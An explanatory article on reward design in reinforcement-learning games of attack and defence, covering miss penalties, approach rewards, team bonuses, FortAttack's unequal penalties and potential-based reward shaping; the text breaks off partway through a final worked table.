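# Reward design in games of attack and defence: how penalties for wasted actions, approach rewards and team bonuses shape strategy

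## How are agents rewarded in a game of attack and defence?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numbers called rewards that mark good and bad results, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of the good ones. Whoever builds the environment chooses the rewards. In a game of attack and defence, one side tries to reach or destroy something and the other tries to prevent this. Often both sides are learning agents that train against each other.

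The obvious way to reward agents in a game of attack and defence is by its result, with a positive number for the winner and a negative one for the loser. This is the native reward. Designers usually add smaller rewards and penalties, such as a penalty for a missed shot, and these can change what the agents learn to do. The effect is easiest to follow in a game small enough to work out by hand.

### One agent learning

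An attacker starts three squares from a base. Each turn, a guard at the base fires or holds fire, and then the attacker advances one square or waits. The guard's shots hit 20% of the time at three squares, 40% at two squares and 80% at one. The attacker wins by reaching the base. The guard wins by hitting the attacker or by keeping it out for six turns. The winner gets a reward of 10 and the loser gets −10.

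The state is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, which here is the attacker's distance and the number of turns left. The attacker's actions are to advance or wait, and the guard's are to fire or hold. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, such as "fire with probability 0.9 when the attacker is one square away". In this game a policy is small enough to write out as a short table, but in larger games it is usually a neural network.

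An agent tries to maximise its return, which is the sum of the rewards it collects from now on. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) gives the usual form, in which a discount factor between 0 and 1 multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, an attacker that walks straight in and wins a reward of 10 on the third turn has a return of 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1 at the start. A factor of 0 would count only the next reward, and a factor of 1 would count all rewards equally. The choice matters a lot in long games, because at 0.9 a reward 100 steps away keeps less than 0.003% of its size.

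How does an agent get from rewards to a better policy? One large family of methods, policy gradients, adjusts the policy's parameters directly. The simplest member is REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992. The agent plays a whole episode and then, for each action it took, makes this change:

θ ← θ + α · G · ∇ ln π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, α is a small step size, G is the return that followed the action, and the last term is the direction of parameter change that makes action *a* more likely in state *s*. A positive return moves the parameters in that direction, and a negative return moves them the opposite way.

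Suppose the guard fires half the time when the attacker is one square away, with a single parameter controlling that probability through the standard S-shaped (logistic) curve and a step size of 0.1. If the guard fires and hits, it gets 10, and the probability of firing in that state rises from 0.50 to 0.62. If instead the shot misses and the attacker walks in, the return is −10 and the probability falls to 0.38. Shots at one square hit four times in five, so increases are more common than decreases, and over many episodes the guard learns to fire there.

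This process is noisy. Suppose the guard misses at three squares, misses again at two, and hits at one. The first shot achieved nothing, but a return of 8.1 followed it, so the update makes firing at three squares more likely. The agent needs to average over many episodes to distinguish useful actions from ones that happened to come before a win. Santana attributes REINFORCE's often slow learning to this variance. A common remedy is to subtract a baseline from the return, roughly what the agent would expect in that state, so that only better-than-usual results make an action more likely.

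### Two agents learning

So far the attacker has been treated as part of the environment, which is correct if its policy never changes. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) states that if every other agent's policy is fixed, the remaining agent faces an ordinary one-agent problem, whose solution is its best response to those policies. Once the attacker learns too, the guard's problem changes from episode to episode. The same shot in the same state leads to different results in week two than in week one, and the usual guarantees that learning will converge no longer apply.

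There is also no longer a single best policy, because each agent's best response depends on the policies of the others (*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, 2026). The solution is instead a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own.

An equilibrium may require players to choose at random. Suppose a base has two doors, and the guard can cover only one while the attacker picks one to enter. If the guard always covers the left door, the attacker goes right. If the guard covers the left door 60% of the time, the attacker still goes right and wins 60% of the time. Only an even split leaves the attacker nothing to exploit, and the attacker must likewise choose each door half the time. Such randomised strategies are called mixed strategies. The two-door game is equivalent to the textbook game of matching pennies, and Garrido-Merchán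 points out that a learner whose policies cannot randomise will never settle in it. The learner will keep cycling through the same responses to its opponent for as long as training lasts.

Agents usually train through self-play, against current or earlier versions of learning opponents. OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions at the team battle game Dota 2 in 2019, played against its latest policy in 80% of training games and against older ones in the other 20% (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). When attack and defence are different roles, each side trains against the other's policy and has to adapt as the other improves. In FortAttack, a game of guards and attackers, guards learned to block the front of a fort, and attackers then learned to slip in from the side (Deka and Sycara, 2020, *Natural Emergence of Heterogeneous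 Strategies in Artificially Intelligent Competitive Teams*).

A guard's average return in self-play depends on the attacker as well as the guard, so a high figure can mean a strong guard or a weak attacker. Garrido-Merchán describes a small game in which a player earns 6.71 against one particular opponent but can guarantee at most 4.74 against one that plays its best response.

### Why a reward for winning alone is slow to learn from

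If the corridor is lengthened to ten squares and the game lasts ten turns, the attacker must advance every turn to arrive in time. An untrained attacker that advances or waits with equal probability will manage this on average once in 1,024 episodes, even if the guard never fires. In all other episodes it gets −10, whether it advanced nine times or not at all, so the reward doesn't indicate which attempts came closer.

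In *Playing FPS Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lample and Chaplot (2016) trained agents for the shooting game Doom, where the score is kills minus suicides. To score, an agent has to explore the map, find an enemy, aim, and hit it with a slow rocket. Most actions therefore earn nothing, and the rare reward arrives long after the actions that led to it. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games* (2021) describes the same problem in a later Doom task, where a kill with the starting pistol takes several hits.

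The standard answer is reward shaping, in which designers add rewards or penalties to the native reward to guide learning. These are usually small and arrive early. In that later Doom task, the agent gets 0.1 for hitting an enemy or picking up an item. Some forms of shaping, above all potential-based shaping, have been proven to leave the best strategies unchanged, but most of the additions designers use have no such proof.

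Shaped rewards help agents learn but aren't strictly necessary, at least with enough computing power. A game of Dota 2 involves about 20,000 decisions, and OpenAI Five learned from many shaped rewards for gold, health, kills and buildings. In a small experiment, Berner and colleagues trained an agent with the win or loss as its only reward. To their surprise, it still learned to beat a hand-written opponent consistently, though it needed far more play than the agent with shaped rewards to reach a given level. Some researchers deliberately reward only the final result. In the defence game of *A Cooperation Graph Approach for Multiagent Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the defenders get +1 if every landmark survives until time runs out and −1 otherwise, because the game is meant to test a method for learning from such sparse rewards.

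### A reward table for the toy game

Three additions to the reward are common in games of attack and defence. A wasted-action penalty lowers an agent's reward when it uses a turn or resource and achieves nothing, such as by firing a shot that hits no opponent. An approach reward is given to an agent for getting closer to a target. A team bonus rewards every member for a team result, whatever each of them did. Here is how they might look in the toy game, with a second guard for the last row.

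| Event | Guard | Attacker | Kind of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker reaches the base | −10 | +10 | Native |
| Guard hits the attacker, or time runs out | +10 | −10 | Native |
| Guard fires and misses | −1 | 0 | Wasted-action penalty |
| Attacker moves one square nearer | 0 | +0.5 | Approach reward |
| Two guards keep the attacker out | +2 each | 0 | Team bonus |

These penalties are small next to 10 and have little effect in a single update. When the guard misses at one square and the attacker walks in, the guard's return is now −11, and the probability of firing falls from 0.50 to 0.37, compared with 0.38 without the penalty. But the penalty applies to every miss in every episode, including episodes the guard wins, so its small effects add up in the same direction.

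The approach reward solves the problem of the ten-square corridor, because an agent that advances nine times now earns 4.5 and one that never advances earns 0. Defenders can receive an approach reward too. *ARBoids* (2025), a study of uncrewed boats that defend a target, rewards the boats for closing in on the attacker. The team bonus goes to the guard that made the hit and also to a guard that never fired. If both guards already receive the native reward, the bonus raises the value of a team win from 10 to 12, which makes every other entry smaller relative to a win. *ARBoids* uses a narrower team bonus. When one boat catches the attacker, a teammate gets 50 only if it is close enough to count as helping.

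These additions also change the toy game from zero-sum to general-sum. With native rewards alone, the two sides' rewards always add up to zero, so one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. With the additions, the total depends on how the agents play. If the guard misses twice and then hits, it gets 10 − 2 = 8 and the attacker gets −10, for a total of −2, without discounting and leaving the approach reward aside. If the guard had hit with its first shot, the total would have been 0.

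Shapley proved in 1953 that in two-player zero-sum games of this kind, every state has a single value and each side has a policy that secures it. A general-sum game, however, can have several equilibria with different rewards for the players, and which one the agents reach may depend on how training happens to go. The two sides' interests are also no longer completely opposed, since the guard now prefers a clean win to a messy one, while the attacker loses 10 either way.

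A matching credit to the other side makes the rewards sum to zero again. In OpenAI Five, Berner and colleagues subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each player's reward. In the toy game, the same rule would turn a guard's miss into −1 for the guard and +1 for the attacker. This is still not the original game, because the attacker now earns a point whenever it draws a wasted shot. Giving both sides the same penalty would not restore the zero sum. If the attacker could shoot too, and also lost 1 for each miss, the total would still fall by 1 with every miss on either side.

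### Missed shots, all shots, and ammunition

Designers can discourage agents from firing indiscriminately in several ways. A wasted-action penalty subtracts reward for each miss, while an action penalty subtracts it for every shot, whether or not it hits. An ammunition limit leaves the reward unchanged but prevents agents from shooting once they run out.

A penalty for missed shots is easy to confuse with a penalty for every shot, and in one well-known case the two are equivalent. ViZDoom, a research platform that uses Doom, has a beginner's task called Basic with one monster that dies from one hit. *ViZDoom* (2016), which introduced the platform, gives the rewards as 101 for the kill and −5 for a missed shot. The current documentation, Farama Foundation's *Default scenarios/environments*, lists 106 for the kill and −5 for every shot. A player that misses twice and then hits gets 101 − 10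 = 91 by the first rule and 106 − 15 = 91 by the second. The totals match because the first hit ends the episode, and the extra 5 points for the kill offset the penalty for that shot. If the monster needed three hits, the second rule would deduct 15 points for the three accurate shots, and the larger kill reward would offset only 5 of them.

An ammunition limit discourages wasted shots through the rules of the game, without changing the rewards. For ViZDoom's Defend the Center task, *Player-1* (2026) lists rewards of +1 per kill and −1 for dying, with no penalty for shooting. But bullets are finite, and *ViZDoom: DRQN with Prioritized Experience Replay* (2018) notes that defeat is inevitable once they run out. An agent that wastes a bullet therefore loses whatever reward that bullet would have earned later.

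The toy game shows how the rules compare. Assume an attacker that always walks straight in, and set the discount factor to 1 to keep the sums plain. The guard's best plan under each rule is then a matter of arithmetic:

| Rule for the guard | Best plan | Chance of stopping the attacker | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free, unlimited shots | Fire at 3, 2 and 1 squares | 90.4% | 8.08 |
| Miss penalty of 1 | Fire at 2 and 1 squares | 88% | 6.88 |
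| Action cost of 1 | Fire at 2 and 1 squares | 88% | 6.00 |
| One bullet, no charge | Fire at 1 square | 80% | 6.00 |

A penalty of 1 point is enough to make the guard give up its long shot, even though winning and losing differ by 20 points. The long shot hits only one time in five, and later shots would stop most of the attackers it hits anyway. Given the penalty, the guard is right to skip the long shot, but it loses slightly more games as a result.

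The miss penalty and the action cost lead to the same plan here, but better aim would affect them differently. A guard that never missed would incur no miss penalty but would still incur the action cost for every hit. When the guard has only one bullet, the effect of firing on its expected return depends on timing. Firing at three squares lowers the expected return from 6 to −6, a 12-point loss that is not listed in the reward table. Firing at one square, when the attacker is about to step into the base, does not lower it.

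## What did FortAttack find when attackers paid more for missed shots?

Both teams can shoot in FortAttack, so both can waste shots, whereas in the toy game only the guard could. Deka and Sycara built FortAttack in 2020 at Carnegie Mellon University to study how two teams of learning agents develop strategies against each other. They penalised both teams for missed shots, but the attackers more heavily. They reported that without this difference, the attackers always won.

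### The game

Five guards defend a fort against five attackers in a flat arena. The fort is a semicircle at the top of the arena. Guards start at random places near the fort, and attackers start near the bottom. Every agent has a laser that kills an opponent inside its beam. The attackers win as soon as one of them reaches the fort. The guards win by killing all five attackers or keeping them out until time runs out.

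*Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning* (2020), a later study that reuses FortAttack, describes an arena 1.6 units wide and 2 units long, with a fort of radius 0.3. An attacker therefore has to cover at least 1.5 units, and there is a gap of 0.5 units on each side of the fort.

At each step an agent picks one action. Deka and Sycara list seven: accelerate in one of four directions, turn clockwise or anticlockwise by a fixed angle, or do nothing. The list omits firing, which the agents clearly can do, so the total is presumably eight. If firing is an action like the others, an agent that fires can't accelerate or turn in the same step, so a missed shot would waste time even without a penalty.

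All the agents on a team share one neural network, so what one guard learns changes how every guard behaves. Deka and Sycara trained both teams' networks together with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that keeps each update small. In each round they collected a fixed amount of play with the current policies, then updated each team separately. Training took one to two days on a laptop.

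### The reward table

Deka and Sycara list nine events that bring a reward or penalty. They give the sign of each and sometimes a rough size, but no numbers.

| Event | Guards | Attackers |
|---|---|---|
| A guard leaves the fort | Penalty for that guard | None |
| A guard returns to the fort | Reward for that guard | None |
| An attacker moves closer to the fort | None | Small reward for that attacker |
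| An attacker moves away from the fort | None | Small penalty for that attacker |
| A guard shoots an attacker | Reward for the shooter | Penalty for the victim |
| An attacker shoots a guard | Penalty for the victim | Reward for the shooter |
| An agent fires and hits no opponent | Low penalty for the shooter | Low penalty for the shooter, but larger than a guard's |
| The last attacker dies | High reward for all living guards | High penalty for the attacker(s) just killed |
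| An attacker reaches the fort | High penalty for all living guards | High reward for that attacker |

The first four rows concern position. Guards lose reward for leaving the fort and gain it for coming back, while attackers gain reward for approaching and get a matching penalty for retreating. An untrained guard therefore gets an early signal to stay near the fort, but this doesn't teach it to aim.

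The next two rows list rewards for kills, which don't depend on what happens afterwards, so a guard that kills an attacker keeps its reward even if the fort falls a moment later. The seventh row is the wasted-action penalty, the only entry that Deka and Sycara describe as differing in size between the teams.

The last two rows reward the two teams differently for the result of the game. Every living guard is rewarded for a win and penalised for a loss, which can affect how much risk each guard takes. Only the attacker that reaches the fort gets the high reward, and its four teammates get nothing for the win. The guards also win if time runs out, but no row rewards them for this or penalises the attackers. As listed, the guards earn a high reward only by killing every attacker.

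### Why the attackers' penalty was larger

Deka and Sycara give two reasons for the larger penalty. They observed that with the penalties set otherwise, "the attackers always managed to win". They also argue that real attackers would want to sneak in and wouldn't shoot often, because shooting would reveal them to the guards.

The realism argument only partly supports FortAttack's rule. A shot reveals the attacker whether or not it hits, so the argument supports penalizing every shot, but FortAttack penalizes only misses. An attacker that shoots and kills a guard has revealed itself just as much, yet it receives a reward and no penalty. Realism also has no bearing on who wins, so only the first reason supports using unequal penalties to balance a game.

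The paper doesn't specify how much larger the attackers' penalty was. The README of the released code, which the software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces in *Emergent Multiagent Strategies*, lists training commands and saved policies but no reward values. The values must be in the code, but they remain unconfirmed, so the attackers' penalty could have been slightly larger or many times larger.

The word "otherwise" is also ambiguous, because the penalties could be made equal either by lowering the attackers' penalty to the guards' level or by raising the guards' penalty to the attackers' level. These changes could let the attackers win for quite different reasons, since the first reduces the attackers' losses from missed shots and the second increases the guards'. Deka and Sycara don't say which version they tried, or whether they tried both.

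### How the strategies developed

With the unequal penalties, neither team stayed ahead for long. Deka and Sycara plotted each team's average reward during training and found that when one team's reward rose, the other's generally fell. They looked at how the agents behaved at the peaks and described six stages.

At first all the agents moved and fired at random. The attackers then learned to approach the fort, and the guards learned to stand in front of it and fire continuously, killing any attacker who entered their field of fire. Next the attackers approached from all directions at once. Some died, but one got in from the side. The guards responded by spreading out across the arena while still firing continuously.

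The attackers next used deception. Most of them advanced on the right, while one held back on the left and slipped in after the guards turned to shoot at the larger group. In the last stage, the guards spread out more and killed attackers before they could sneak past.

A guard that fires continuously misses with most of its shots, so this strategy is only worthwhile if the penalty for missing is small. The last guard strategy seems to have been less wasteful. *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning* describes the continuous-fire guards as flashing their lasers regardless of what the attackers do, and the final guards as shooting only to kill. One would expect a small penalty to produce this change over many episodes. The change might also have come from guards learning to aim, since a guard that is turning to track an attacker has less time to fire at nothing.

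People named the stages by watching the agents, without measuring how spread out or deceptive a team was. The README and the paper also label the strategies somewhat differently. The README calls the attackers' strategy "sneaking" at both saved checkpoints 650 and 1600, while the paper's sequence has deception as the attackers' second strategy.

Deka and Sycara also used the saved attackers to train stronger guards, a method they call ensemble training. At the start of each episode they picked one attacker strategy at random from the pool, so the guards had to learn a single policy that worked against all of them. The command in Ecosyste.ms' copy of the README starts with the guards from checkpoint 2520, the last stage, and sets them against attackers from checkpoints 220, 650, 1240, 1600 and 2520. This time the guards' reward rose steadily instead of going up and down.

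The guards' reward rises steadily partly because the saved attackers no longer learn, so they can't push it back down. The result shows that one guard policy can keep improving against a mixture of known attacks, but not that these guards would hold out against attackers who could adapt to them, as the attackers could when they "always" won.

### Equal within a team, unequal between teams

One of the paper's main claims is that agents with a "symmetric reward structure" can come to play different roles. The structure is symmetric in that teammates share the same reward rules, although the penalties differ between attackers and guards. Nobody assigned one attacker to hold back while the others drew fire, or gave it a special reward for doing so.

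The five attackers share one policy network, which probably helps to explain how this division of roles could arise. In the deception strategy, the attackers on the right tend to die and be penalised, while the one on the left collects the high reward. If each attacker had learned separately, the decoys would have had good reason to stop being decoys. With a shared policy, the successful attacker's experience changes all five, and they learn a single rule that leads to different actions from different positions.

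The larger penalty for attackers doesn't undermine this finding, since it applies to all five attackers alike. But it does qualify the paper's claim that competition generated strong agents from scratch without any expert knowledge. The rules of the game and the learning method were not enough by themselves. Deka and Sycara report that they had to adjust the penalties before the guards could win at all, and without some wins on each side, the other side would have had little to respond to.

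### How good is the evidence?

The observation deserves some weight because Deka and Sycara saw it while building the environment and changed the design in response. It is also hard to mistake one team always winning for a small fluctuation.

FortAttack (2020) mentions this effect in only one sentence of an appendix and reports no experiment to support it. The paper gives no win rates under equal or unequal penalties, and no results for a range of penalty sizes, so a reader can't tell whether the effect grows gradually or appears at some threshold. It also doesn't report repeated training runs with different random seeds, which determine an agent's starting network and its random choices. Two runs with identical rewards can end in different strategies, so one run per setting isn't enough to separate that variation from the effect of the penalty.

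In the run whose reward curves Deka and Sycara published, the lead switches between attackers and guards several times. If they had stopped that run while the attackers were sneaking past the guards, the attackers would have looked dominant there too. The word "always" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how long the runs with other penalties lasted and whether the guards in those runs had time to learn a counter-strategy.

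The curves also don't show win rates, because the rewards they plot include the penalties. Suppose each attacker misses ten shots per episode, and the designer raises the penalty from 0.1 to 0.5 per miss. If the attackers don't change their behaviour, their average reward drops by 4 although they win just as often. A fair comparison has to count wins and change only the penalty. *MiniHedgemony Asymmetric Reward Structures in Self Play Wargames*, a Stanford course project, studies loss aversion and action costs this way in a two-player wargame, keeping the actions and starting conditions the same.

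Unequal penalties were a fix that let the main study go ahead, which makes the lack of a comparison easier to understand. The abstract of the 2021 conference version by Deka and Sycara is about how complex strategies emerge and doesn't mention penalties. The same is true of the abstract of Deka's 2021 master's thesis, *On Combining Reinforcement Learning & Adversarial Training*, which includes FortAttack.

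### What later users changed

Other researchers have since used FortAttack, mostly to study ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent must cooperate with teammates it has never trained with. In the "open" version of the problem, teammates also come and go during an episode. None of the three studies described here compares equal with unequal penalties, but two publish reward values.

In *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning*, one guard learns while saved policies from Deka and Sycara control all the other agents. A later version of this work, *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2022), also has one guard learning among agents with fixed policies. The learning guard's rewards are:

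| Event | 2020 version | 2022 version |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker reaches the fort | −10 | −1 |
| An attacker shoots the learning guard | −3 | −0.3 |
| The fort survives until time runs out | +10 | +1 |
| The learning guard shoots an attacker | +3 | +0.3 |
| The learning guard fires | −0.1 | None listed |
| Length of an episode | 200 steps | 100 steps |

The first four rewards in *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2022) are a tenth of the earlier ones, but that alone doesn't change which behaviour is best. The main difference is that the 2020 version penalises firing, while the 2022 version lists no penalty for shots or misses. Both versions also reward the guard when time runs out, which Deka and Sycara's table leaves out, and neither lists a reward for staying near the fort.

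Counting only the 0.1 penalty for a shot and the reward of 3 for a kill, a shot is worth taking if it has more than a 3.3% chance of hitting (0.1 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.033). But the penalty adds up for a guard that never stops firing, reaching 20 points over a full episode of 200 steps. Holding the fort earns only 10, so the guard would have to kill at least four attackers to come out ahead, leaving discounting aside. Continuous fire, the strategy that first brought the guards success in the original game, would often lose points here, even when it protected the fort.

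A kill also has a different value in both of these studies, because an agent that has been shot can come back. The wait is up to 80 steps after a shot at the closest possible range and gets shorter with distance. In a 100-step episode, a kill at close range removes an attacker for most of the game, but one from long range removes it only briefly.

*Knowledge-based and Data-driven Reasoning and Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Dodampegama and Sridharan, 2022) moved further from the original. It used three guards and three attackers, with hand-written policies for every agent except one guard. That guard chooses its actions by reasoning logically from stated rules about the game and simple predictions of what the others will do. One of its default assumptions is that attackers usually can't shoot, which it can revise if it sees otherwise. Because the attackers' policies were written by hand,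 a penalty for missed shots could not change their behaviour.

All three studies fix the attackers' policies, so none can show what attackers would learn under a different penalty. The saved attackers in the 2020 version keep the shooting habits they learned under the original penalties. They evidently did shoot sometimes, because the study reports that a trained attacker may shoot a badly placed guard before the guard can fire. The larger penalty therefore at most reduced the attackers' shooting.

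### Why might the attackers have won?

Several features of the game could explain why attackers won when their penalty for missed shots was no larger than the guards', but nobody has tested these explanations against each other in FortAttack.

The simplest explanation is that the attackers need only one success. Suppose the guards stop each attacker 80% of the time, independently of the others. They stop all five only 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of the time, so the attackers win about two games in three. To win half the games, the guards would have to stop each attacker about 87% of the time. This handicap is the same whatever the penalties are, and it doesn't explain why a penalty for missed shots would help, since attackers can reach the fort without firing.

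The penalty makes more sense if the attackers were winning partly by shooting guards, since each guard killed leaves a wider gap in the defence. If losing two guards reduced the chance of stopping each attacker from 90% to 70%, the guards' chance of stopping all five would fall from 59% to 17%. When the penalty for missing is small, attackers can take speculative shots at long range. A larger penalty would discourage these shots, and more guards would survive. This hypothesis gives the attackers' penalty the most direct role, and counting the guards killed under equal penalties would be a good first test of it.

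The guards may also have learned more slowly. The approach reward encourages attackers to move in the right direction from the first episode. A guard gets no reward for firing until it hits someone, which requires being at the right distance and facing the right way. *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning* identifies this as a particular difficulty for guards in FortAttack, made worse by attackers who shoot first. The study also trained a single guard with each of six learning methods, using the same rewards and opponents, and found large differences. Average test scores ranged from −3.5 to 16.8 over eight training runs per method. An advantage for attackers might therefore reflect how well the guards learn as much as the rules of the game. In that case, a larger penalty for attackers could have worked by holding them back while the guards caught up, and better guards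 might not have needed it.

Finally, the guards' own penalty might have been the problem. If Deka and Sycara had made the penalties equal by raising the guards' to the attackers' level, continuous fire could have lost the guards too much reward before they had learned anything better. The guards would then have stopped shooting, and the attackers could have walked in. In that case, the important part of the design would be the guards' low penalty for missing, and the size of the attackers' penalty might hardly matter.

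## Which added rewards leave the best strategies unchanged?

In the toy game, a penalty of 1 point per miss made the guard give up its long shot and lose slightly more games. Approach rewards can go wrong more severely. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a learning agent for riding a bicycle toward a goal. It learned to ride in small circles, collecting the reward repeatedly without reaching the goal. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes this case and another in which a soccer robot, rewarded for touching the ball, learned to stand next to it and vibrate.

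*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traced well-known bugs of this kind to the form of the added reward. It also described potential-based shaping, a form that can't cause them.

### Paying for changes in a score

The designer first gives every state *s* a score, its potential Φ(s). Whenever the agent moves from state *s* to state *s′*, it receives an extra reward:

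F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor. The agent gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves. The designer can choose any potential, and Ng and colleagues show how to build one from the distance to a goal or from subgoals.

Suppose an attacker starts 2.0 units from a fort, its potential is minus its distance from the fort, and there is no discounting. The added reward for each move then equals the reduction in distance. An attacker that walks straight in with four steps of 0.5 receives 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 in total. An attacker that advances to 1.2, retreats to 1.7, advances to 0.6 and then enters the fort receives 0.8 − 0.5 + 1.1 + 0.6, which is also 2.0.

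An attacker earns 2.0 on every route to the fort, because each step back subtracts exactly what the same step forward added. If retreating carried no penalty, the second attacker would collect 2.5, and an attacker that paced back and forth could collect as much as it liked. FortAttack penalises attackers for retreating, but the paper doesn't give the sizes of its rewards and penalties, so readers can't tell whether they match.

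### Why the payments cancel

Discounting makes the sum longer but doesn't change the idea. Over three steps, shaping adds this to the return:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

In the expanded sum, γΦ(s₁) and γ²Φ(s₂) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀) remains. Over N steps, this cancellation, called telescoping, leaves γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). In a game that never ends, the first term shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Shaping then adds −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started.

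The same argument works from any state along the way. If advancing is worth 6 and waiting is worth 4 in a state with potential 1.5, shaping lowers both values by 1.5, to 4.5 and 2.5, so advancing is still better by 2. Ng and colleagues proved that an agent learning alone has the same set of optimal policies with and without the shaping, however badly the designer chose the potential.

The γ in the formula is essential. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the designer rewards only the change in distance. An attacker that steps 0.5 forward and then 0.5 back gets 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.05, so pacing earns a reward again. With the correct formula, an attacker that stands still at distance 2.0 gets 0.9 × (−2.0) + 2.0 = 0.2 per turn. Waiting forever is worth 0.2 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 2.0, exactly what the attacker gets from shaping if it goes in, so shaping gives it no reason to wait. Bahrpeyma (2026)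 makes the general point in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that individual rewards around a loop can be positive, but no policy can raise its total by looping.

### From one agent to two sides

In a game, the result has to be about Nash equilibria instead of a single best policy, and Devlin and Kudenko (2011) extended the proof to cover them in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*. If all the other agents keep their policies fixed, shaping changes one agent's return by the same constant whatever that agent does, so its best responses stay the same. Since this holds for every agent, the original and shaped games have the same equilibria.

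Lu, Schwartz and Givigi proved this independently in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2011) and let each player have its own potential. A designer can therefore guide attackers by their distance to the fort and guards by something else, or guide only one side. If the native rewards sum to zero, the two sides' shaped returns sum to a constant that neither side's play affects, so their interests remain completely opposed. This is not true with a miss penalty.

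### What "necessity" claims

Lu and colleagues also proved that the potential-based form is necessary. For any shaping reward without this form, there may be some game in which that reward changes the equilibrium, though it need not do so in every game.

The proof uses a small game in which only player 1's choice matters. Player 1 can go from state 1 to state 3 directly or through state 2. Suppose the shaping adds 1 point in total for the detour and nothing for the direct route, a difference that no potential could produce. Suppose also that the direct route has a native reward of half that difference, 0.5. Without shaping, player 1 should go directly, for 0.5 instead of 0. With shaping, it should take the detour, for 1 instead of 0.5. But if the direct route had a native reward of 5, the same shaping would not change the best route.

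The toy game's miss penalty is not potential-based, but it changes the guard's best plan only if it is large enough. Against an attacker that always walks straight in, the guard's long shot raises its expected native return by 0.48 and adds 0.656 misses on average. A penalty below about 0.73 per miss (0.48 ÷ 0.656) therefore leaves the guard's best plan unchanged, while the penalty of 1 changes it.

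Ng and colleagues had attached a similar condition to their one-agent result, warning that other additions may lead to worse policies without further assumptions about the problem. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) goes further and characterises all the changes to the reward that preserve optimal policies in a given task. The theory therefore doesn't establish whether the attackers' larger miss penalty in FortAttack changed the equilibria. That depends on the penalty's size and the rules of the game.

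### When the episode ends

Games of attack and defence usually end, so the term γᴺΦ(s_N) doesn't disappear. If a guard kills the attacker at distance 0.5, the attacker keeps the 1.5 it has collected. The attacker's choices affect where it dies, so these leftover rewards can change which plan is best.

Suppose the attacker can either rush the fort or try to flank it. Winning is worth 10 and losing −10, again without discounting. Flanking works more often, but if it fails, the attacker ends no closer to the fort than it started.

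| Plan | Chance of winning | Distance at the end after a loss | Expected native return | Expected return with leftover payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flank | 10% | 2.0 | −8.00 | −7.80 |
| Rush | 5% | 0.5 | −9.00 | −7.48 |

The approach payments make rushing look better, although it wins half as often. A failed rush still earns 1.5, and most rushes fail.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, showed that setting the potential to zero in whatever state the episode ends removes this distortion, including when the episode ends because time has run out. The same state can keep its usual potential when an agent only passes through it.

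The effect is easiest to see if the potential is 2.0 minus the distance, so that it starts at 0. The attacker killed at distance 0.5 has collected 1.5 in shaping rewards, and the shaping reward for its last step is now 0 − 1.5 = −1.5. An attacker that enters the fort also loses all the shaping reward it has collected. Shaping therefore adds 0 to both totals, and flanking is again the better plan. With the earlier potential of minus the distance, shaping would add 2.0 to both totals, so flanking would still be better.

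Grześ illustrated the problem with a choice between two final states. One has a native reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has a native reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. If the agent keeps the final potentials, it prefers the state with no native reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.10, as it nearly always is in practice. Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the last step, but that doesn't help, because the states just before the end can have the same difference in potential.

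The correction also has a drawback. In the ten-square corridor from the first section, an attacker that advanced nine times earned 4.5 from its approach reward, while one that never moved earned 0. With a corrected potential, both get the same total. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that when only reaching the goal brings a native reward, all episodes that miss it end with the same return. The agent then can't tell from its returns how close it came. That study keeps non-zero final potentials to speed up learning, but loses the guarantee that the best policy stays unchanged.

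### Why a penalty for misses is different

A potential-based reward depends only on the states before and after a step. Suppose the attacker advances from two squares away to one, while the guard either fires and misses or holds fire. With unlimited ammunition, the change of state is the same in both cases. The miss penalty subtracts 1 only if the guard fires and misses, so no potential can reproduce it.

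The ordinary penalty for misses can be reproduced with a potential if the state includes the number of misses so far, but the guard then gets the lost points back when the episode ends. If the potential is minus the number of misses and there is no discounting, each miss lowers the potential by 1 and the guard loses 1 point. The potential has to return to zero at the end of the episode, so a guard that has missed three times goes from −3 to 0 on the last step and regains its 3 points.

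With discounting, the guard gets the refund partly in instalments. This is what happens with a discount factor of 0.9 when the guard misses on the first of four steps and doesn't miss again:

| Step | Potential before | Potential after | Payment | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (miss) | 0 | −1 | −0.9 | −0.900 |
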